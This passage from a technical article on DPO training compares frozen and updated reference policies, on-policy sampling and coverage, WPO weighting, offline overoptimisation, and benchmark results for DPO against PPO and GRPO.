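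The consequences could be worse for PLC-DPO, which compares each margin with a running average. If the average were 3 with a standard deviation of 1, a reset would place every pair three standard deviations below it. PLC-DPO would then treat nearly every label as flipped until the average fell. RW-DPO recalculates its scale, but margins are tiny just after a reset, so dividing by their spread would magnify differences that mean very little. Either method would need a new warm-up after each reset.

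An EMA reference avoids the sudden jump, but the margin then mainly reflects how the policy has moved recently, which at a decay of 0.995 means over the last few hundred steps. Labels that the policy fitted long ago would have margins near zero, whether they were correct or wrong.

The simplest solution is to use two references, an updated one in the loss and a fixed one for the weights. This adds little computation, because the fixed model's log-probabilities never change. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), which trains a model on one preference objective after another, does something similar for evaluation. Each stage's reference is the model from the end of the previous stage, but the reported margins always use the original model, which keeps them on one scale.

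Abas and colleagues likewise recommend computing weights from a frozen or delayed copy of the model, so that the model doesn't reinforce its own judgments. The frozen copy is safer, since a delayed one picks up the policy's mistakes after a few hundred steps. TUR-DPO's weights come from reasoning graphs, so resetting the reference policy doesn't change them.

Weights from an outside source may even work better with a moving reference. With a frozen reference, a low weight gradually loses its influence. If the reference follows the policy closely, the sigmoid factor in the gradient stays near 0.5 and the weight scales every update. If each pair's margin were independent of the others, a pair with a weight of 0.6 would gain 60% as much margin as a pair with full weight, however long training lasted. A low weight on a wrong label would still slow the damage without stopping it.

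### What training libraries do by default

Common libraries keep the reference policy frozen unless the user chooses otherwise. In TRL, a widely used library, the trainer uses the initial policy as the reference if the user supplies none, according to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*. Updating the reference is a separate option, and *dpo trainer*, another guide to TRL, lists it as off by default. EasyDeL's *dpo config* has the same default.

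TRL's version of TR-DPO combines soft and hard updates. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, it mixes the policy into the reference at a chosen interval, using a chosen weight. EasyDeL sets the weight to 0.9 and the interval to 64 steps. If the weight applies to the policy, as α does in TR-DPO, the result is close to a hard update every 64 steps.

Updating also rules out some ways of saving memory. The Hugging Face trainer does not allow updating with precomputed reference log-probabilities, which would become outdated as the reference changed. It also does not support updating for models with small trainable adapters when there is no separate copy of the reference. Updating adds little computing time. Gorbatovski and colleagues measured an increase of 4.0% for soft updates and 2.9% for hard ones.

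## What is lost by training without the model's own samples?

Updating the reference changes what β penalises, but a policy trained on a fixed dataset still learns only from the responses in it. PPO and similar methods keep sampling new responses from the policy as it changes. In the most direct comparison so far, these fresh samples account for nearly all of reinforcement learning's advantage over DPO, and DPO gains about as much when it is also trained on fresh samples.

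### Responses that no pair contains

Coverage is how well the sampled responses represent those that the ideal policy would give. Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, to which the starting model gives probabilities of 50% (A), 30% (B), 19.9% (C) and 0.1% (D). D is the best answer and C is gibberish, but the dataset only compares A with B. The DPO loss then depends on the ratio of A's probability to B's and on nothing else, so these two policies have exactly the same loss:

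| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible policy | 60% | 30% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| Broken policy | 2% | 1% | 96.9% | 0.1% |

An uncertainty weight multiplies both policies' losses by the same number, and an offset shifts both margins equally, so the two policies still have the same loss. A real network shares parameters between responses, so training on A and B also changes the probabilities of C and D, but the loss does not control whether they rise or fall.

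Fresh samples would quickly expose the broken policy, which writes gibberish almost every time. D is harder to find, because there is an 82% chance that 100 pairs from the starting model won't include it. Once a larger batch includes D and training raises its probability to 5%, another 100 pairs would contain it about ten times. If the model practically never produces D, sampling won't find it, and someone has to add it to the data.

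*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports that, at low β, a model trained with offline DPO often lost the required output format on unfamiliar inputs. GRPO, which samples a group of responses from the model for each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group average, kept the format every time, even without a KL penalty.

### How fresh samples speed up learning

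Kim and colleagues analyse on-policy DPO, a form of iterative DPO that keeps the starting model as the reference in every round. The optimum therefore stays the same from round to round, so any gain must come from the samples rather than from a weakening KL penalty.

Their theory describes each response by a list of features and measures how much those features vary across a policy's responses. The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio, over all combinations of features, of the variance under the ideal policy to the variance under the sampling policy, so a large C means poor coverage. C never exceeds the highest ratio, over all responses, of the ideal policy's probability to the sampling policy's, which would be 100 if the ideal policy gave D a probability of 10%.

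Kim and colleagues construct a problem in which methods that learn only from the starting model's samples have an error of at least about √(C/n) after n labelled pairs, so reducing the error to ε takes about C/ε² pairs. On-policy DPO avoids this limit if each batch has at least about C pairs. Each round brings the policy closer to the ideal one, which improves coverage for the next. The error shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor of about R/√n, where n is now the batch size and R bounds the initial distance between the two policies' parameters.

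Suppose C is 1,000 and R is 5. Ignoring constants, reaching an error ε of 0.1 takes 100,000 pairs offline and about 10,000 on-policy. Reaching 0.01 takes 10 million pairs offline and 1.6 million on-policy. Kim and colleagues call the separation exponential because C is multiplied by 1/ε² offline but only by a logarithm on-policy. However, on-policy DPO still needs about R²/ε² pairs to average out noisy labels, so in this example it can never reduce the number of pairs by more than a factor of 40. Its advantage is largest when coverage is very poor, since C can grow exponentially with R.

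The proof assumes that:

- policies are linear in fixed features, and the ideal policy is one of them
- labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly
- rewards are bounded
- each round finds the exact minimum of its loss.

The lower bound is also a worst case, with a single prompt and a starting model chosen to be unhelpful. An ordinary SFT model may have much better coverage.

Well-chosen fixed data can help too. Kim and colleagues prove that the dependence on C disappears if half of each batch comes from a fixed set of responses designed to minimise the worst-case prediction variance. Two rounds are then enough. But the design requires solving an optimisation problem for every prompt, and their experiments do not test it. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) takes the more practical approach of generating many responses and spending the labelling budget on the most informative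 pairs. It proves matching upper and lower bounds on how far the choice of pairs leaves a DPO-trained policy from the optimum.

### On-policy DPO and distillation in practice

Kim and colleagues trained a Pythia model of about one billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using five rounds of on-policy DPO with a larger reward model as the judge. They trained a second policy for five epochs on only the first round's pairs. The on-policy model kept improving, while the second policy stopped improving early and then got worse.

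They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 32.0%. Preference distillation is the two-sided soft-label loss with the original reference. The last row is a version of REBEL that subtracts from each new target part of the implicit reward already learned, so that repeated rounds do not keep adding the same reward.

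| Method | Fixed samples | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 45.4 | – | – |
| Preference distillation | 36.5 | 37.9 | 41.4 | 44.0 | – | – |
| REBEL | 33.9 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 43.6 | 42.9 |
| REBEL with corrected reward | – | 39.0 | 42.2 | 42.7 | 43.9 | 44.1 |

On-policy DPO overtook the fixed-sample version only in the second round, which makes sense because both versions use samples from the starting model in the first. But on-policy DPO also had more data, since three rounds of new samples supply three times as many labelled pairs as three epochs on one batch. Drawing new pairs from the starting model in every round would show how much of the gain comes from sampling from the updated model rather than from having more data. Outside chat, on-policy DPO after three rounds was less than one point ahead of the fixed-sample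 version on GSM8K and two common-sense tests, Winogrande and HellaSwag, but up to 1.6 points behind on MMLU, ARC and TruthfulQA, which test knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness.

DPO was ahead of preference distillation after every round, so the theoretical advantage of reward gaps over random labels did not appear here. In the summarisation runs, the reward scores decided each label. If they also did so in the chat runs, DPO's labels contained no random noise for distillation to remove. REBEL's decline after round three fits the theory that repeated updates to the reference push the policy too far, but the decline was less than one point and could be chance.

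### Weighting pairs by how likely the policy is to write them

Weighted preference optimisation (WPO), from Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, tries to imitate fresh samples with an existing dataset. Imagine drawing pairs from the current policy and keeping only those that the dataset can label. Each pair would turn up in proportion to π(chosen)·π(rejected), so WPO uses a weight of this kind:

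loss = −w(chosen)·w(rejected)·log σ(z)

Because the probability of a whole response is tiny, w averages over tokens. It also divides each token's probability by the average probability of tokens sampled from the policy at that point. Without this division, the policy's own samples would get low weights on prompts where many continuations are plausible. If a response's tokens typically have a probability of 0.3 where sampled tokens would average 0.6, its w is 0.5, and a pair of two such responses gets a weight of 0.25.

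WPO's weight reflects how likely the policy is to write the two responses, not how certain the label is. If a dataset compares an excellent GPT-4 answer with an obviously wrong one, the label is almost certainly right, but WPO gives the pair a low weight if the policy would write neither response. Two equally good answers from the policy itself get a weight near 1, although their label is essentially random. Like TUR-DPO's weight, WPO's weight can't detect flipped labels.

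Weighting each response by the policy's probability of producing it is also an imperfect substitute for sampling from the policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that this weight corrects for the source of the data only if that source produced every response with equal probability. In general, the weight should be the policy's probability of the response divided by the source's probability of it. Otherwise, responses that the source produced often count too heavily.

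Zhou and colleagues tested WPO on pairs from other models and on a hybrid dataset that combined the SFT model's samples with GPT-4-Turbo's answers. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over five seeds.

| Training pairs | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, WPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, WPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' responses | 20.6 | 24.4 | 28.2 | 33.8 |
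| Hybrid | 37.9 | 42.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |

WPO's weights add between 1.6 and 5.6 points, but changing the data adds 16 or 17 points to DPO. Some of that gain comes from GPT-4-Turbo's answers and labels rather than from the policy's own samples. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that WPO does not close the gap to on-policy training. They also found that using only the policy's own samples helped the Llama model but slightly hurt the Mistral model, whose SFT version wrote weaker answers.

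The rejected response's weight matters more than the chosen one's. Weighting pairs by w(rejected) alone worked about as well as the full weight, while w(chosen) alone usually did worse than DPO. This may be because lowering the probability of a mistake the policy never makes achieves little.

WPO also helped little when the chosen responses were unlike anything the model would produce. Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, trained a 300-million-parameter speech model to prefer real recordings to its own output. At β = 0.1, the word error rate rose from 3.87% before training to 4.59% with DPO and 4.81% with WPO. At β = 0.01, it reached 29.78% with DPO and 25.57% with WPO. With two losses that score the chosen and rejected responses separately, it stayed below 3.8% at both settings.

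### Offline losses also overoptimise

When the margin z is small, the DPO loss is approximately 0.693 − z/2 + z²/8. The linear term pushes the margin up, and the squared term limits the increase. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) use this expansion in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* to explain why the KL penalty weakens in offline training. If both responses come from the current policy, the squared term's average gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the KL divergence. If they come from the starting model, the two gradients' directions diverge as the policy moves away from that model, and in an example with four responses they can oppose each other.

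They then trained Llama-3.2-3B on Reddit summaries that a "gold" reward model had labelled. At β = 0.01, DPO and several regularised variants reached their best win rates after 30–40% of the data and then declined. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise describes these losses as sharing a pattern in which performance rises and then falls as the policy moves away from the reference. Overoptimisation therefore still occurs without an explicit reward model.

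To correct the mismatch, Nguyen and colleagues weight each pair by the product of its two responses' π/πref ratios. A pair whose responses have both halved in probability gets a weight of 0.25. They cap the weight to control its variance, although the published formula sets a minimum. With this weight, performance no longer fell late in training. On Anthropic's dialogues, GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers over the dataset's chosen ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO. The average weight shrinks as the policy drifts, so the method works partly like early stopping. The weighting still can't supply responses that the reference would not produce.

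Coverage may not be the whole explanation. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tang and others in which online methods also overoptimised, though less severely than offline methods. In that study, neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data convincingly explained the difference.

Reinforcement learning has its own coverage problem, because the reward model has to score responses unlike those in its training data. Ackermann and colleagues stop training at intervals and refit the reward model to the original labels, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is likely to produce. They also move the KL reference to the current policy. On Reddit summaries, the changes together raised a one-billion-parameter Pythia policy's win rate over the dataset's reference summaries from 59.6% with ordinary PPO to 71.7%. Moving the KL reference alone raised it to 67.5%, which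 is about two thirds of the gain. The new weights had limited scope to help because they were raised to the power of 0.001, which made them nearly equal. If a pair's probability changed by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, its weight would change by only about 10%.

### Is it the sampling or the policy gradient?

Offline DPO and PPO differ in both the source of their samples and their loss. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, separated these two factors by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varying how often the model that generates samples received the latest parameters. The mathematics runs used about 260,000 problems with checkable answers, and the chat runs used 1,000 prompts and an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

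| Training | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| DPO, sampler updated every 100 steps | 58.9 | – |
| DPO, sampler updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| DPO, sampler updated every 5 steps | – | 78.7 |
| DPO, sampler updated every step | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 |

On mathematics, fully online DPO scores 5.0 points higher than offline DPO, and switching to GRPO's policy gradient barely changes the result. Sampling from a policy up to 100 steps old works just as well on mathematics but was unstable on chat. GRPO scores lower than DPO on AlpacaEval but higher on Arena-Hard (54.3 to 50.4, with GPT-4o as the judge), so neither loss is clearly better.

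The experiment does not perfectly isolate the effect of fresh samples, because some runs updated the reference along with the sampler. On mathematics, response length tended to collapse when online DPO used a frozen reference, which lowered the validation reward. Kim and colleagues' runs with a frozen reference were stable, but those runs used summaries and chat and lasted only a few rounds.

### Comparisons between offline DPO and reinforcement learning

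Other controlled studies give mixed results. Ackermann and colleagues used the Skywork reward model both to label the training pairs and to judge the policies. The table shows how often each policy beat the dataset's reference responses.

| Task | Model | Offline DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Pythia-1B | 43.7 | 62.9 |
| Reddit summaries | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.1 | 80.5 |
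| Reddit summaries | Pythia-2.8B | 64.8 | 47.3 |
| Reddit summaries | Pythia-6.9B | 70.3 | 64.9 |
| Short chat answers | Pythia-1B | 12.4 | 21.3 |
| Short chat answers | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67.6 | 66.1 |

Each method does better in three comparisons. Reinforcement learning used GRPO for the largest model and PPO for the others. Only the first row averages several seeds. On summaries, PPO trained on 300,000 samples and DPO on 100,000, because DPO got worse with longer training. In a separate test, the offline methods did better than PPO when labelled pairs were scarce, but worse when they were plentiful.

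Two studies using GSM8K maths problems seem to contradict each other. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, used about 235 hours of H100 GPU time to train Qwen2.5 models on pairs of their own answers to the 7,473 training problems. Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou (2025), in *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, used small adapters to train the same model family on about 1,200 examples and tested it on 200 questions. Both studies used forms of GRPO.

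| Parameters | DPO, Li | GRPO, Li | DPO, Mohammadi and colleagues | GRPO, Mohammadi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 34.0 | 32.5 | – | – |
| 1.5 billion | 49.1 | 58.0 | 31.5 | 25.0 |
| 3 billion | 14.4 | – | 16.5 | 5.5 |
| 7 billion | 83.9 | – | 43.5 | 72.0 |
| 14 billion | – | – | 74.0 | 75.5 |

Differences in answer format probably explain much of this variation. Before training, Li's 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.9% when the grader accepted answers in any format but 10.7% when it required a specific one. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 75.8% in Li's test, so the 43.5% that Mohammadi and colleagues report for DPO at that size may also reflect badly formatted answers. GRPO had an advantage there because its reward explicitly included credit for format. In Li's study, its lead at 1.5 billion parameters disappeared on the harder MATH problems, where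 the best and worst of five methods differed by half a point.

Li also compared DPO with 19 modified losses, including IPO and cDPO, at 1.5 billion parameters, and none was significantly better. The pairs came from problems with known answers, so few labels were likely to be wrong, and losses designed for noisy labels had little to correct.

TUR-DPO's near tie with PPO fits this mixed record, though that comparison used too few examples to be conclusive. The early case for DPO rested mainly on saving computation. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, reports that InstructGPT used 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for PPO. PPO therefore took about 12 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning, but less than 2% of the 3,640 petaflop/s-days used to pre-train GPT-3.

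### Which methods do practitioners choose?

Whether to train on the model's own samples depends partly on the task. Lanchantin and colleagues describe DPO as popular for open-ended tasks, where its simple offline training appeals. They say GRPO has been widely used for reasoning models since DeepSeek-R1, which applied it on a large scale to problems with checkable answers.

Smaller projects sometimes prefer DPO because it needs less tuning. *StatLLaMA* (2026), which describes a small model specialised in statistics, reports that results from three GRPO configurations were highly sensitive to settings and to the mix of training data. The project switched to DPO, which gave more balanced results. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a success rate of 0.21 with DPO and 0.18 with GRPO when training a planner,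 a task that mainly requires ranking alternative plans. Neither project shows which method a developer with enough computing power to tune reinforcement learning would choose.

DPO with occasional fresh samples is a compromise between offline and fully online training. Between updates to the sampler, many machines can generate and score responses in parallel without waiting for the trainer. Lanchantin and colleagues expect this to be most useful for large models, which take a lot of compute to sample from, and for agents, whose tasks can take so long that training would otherwise have to wait.
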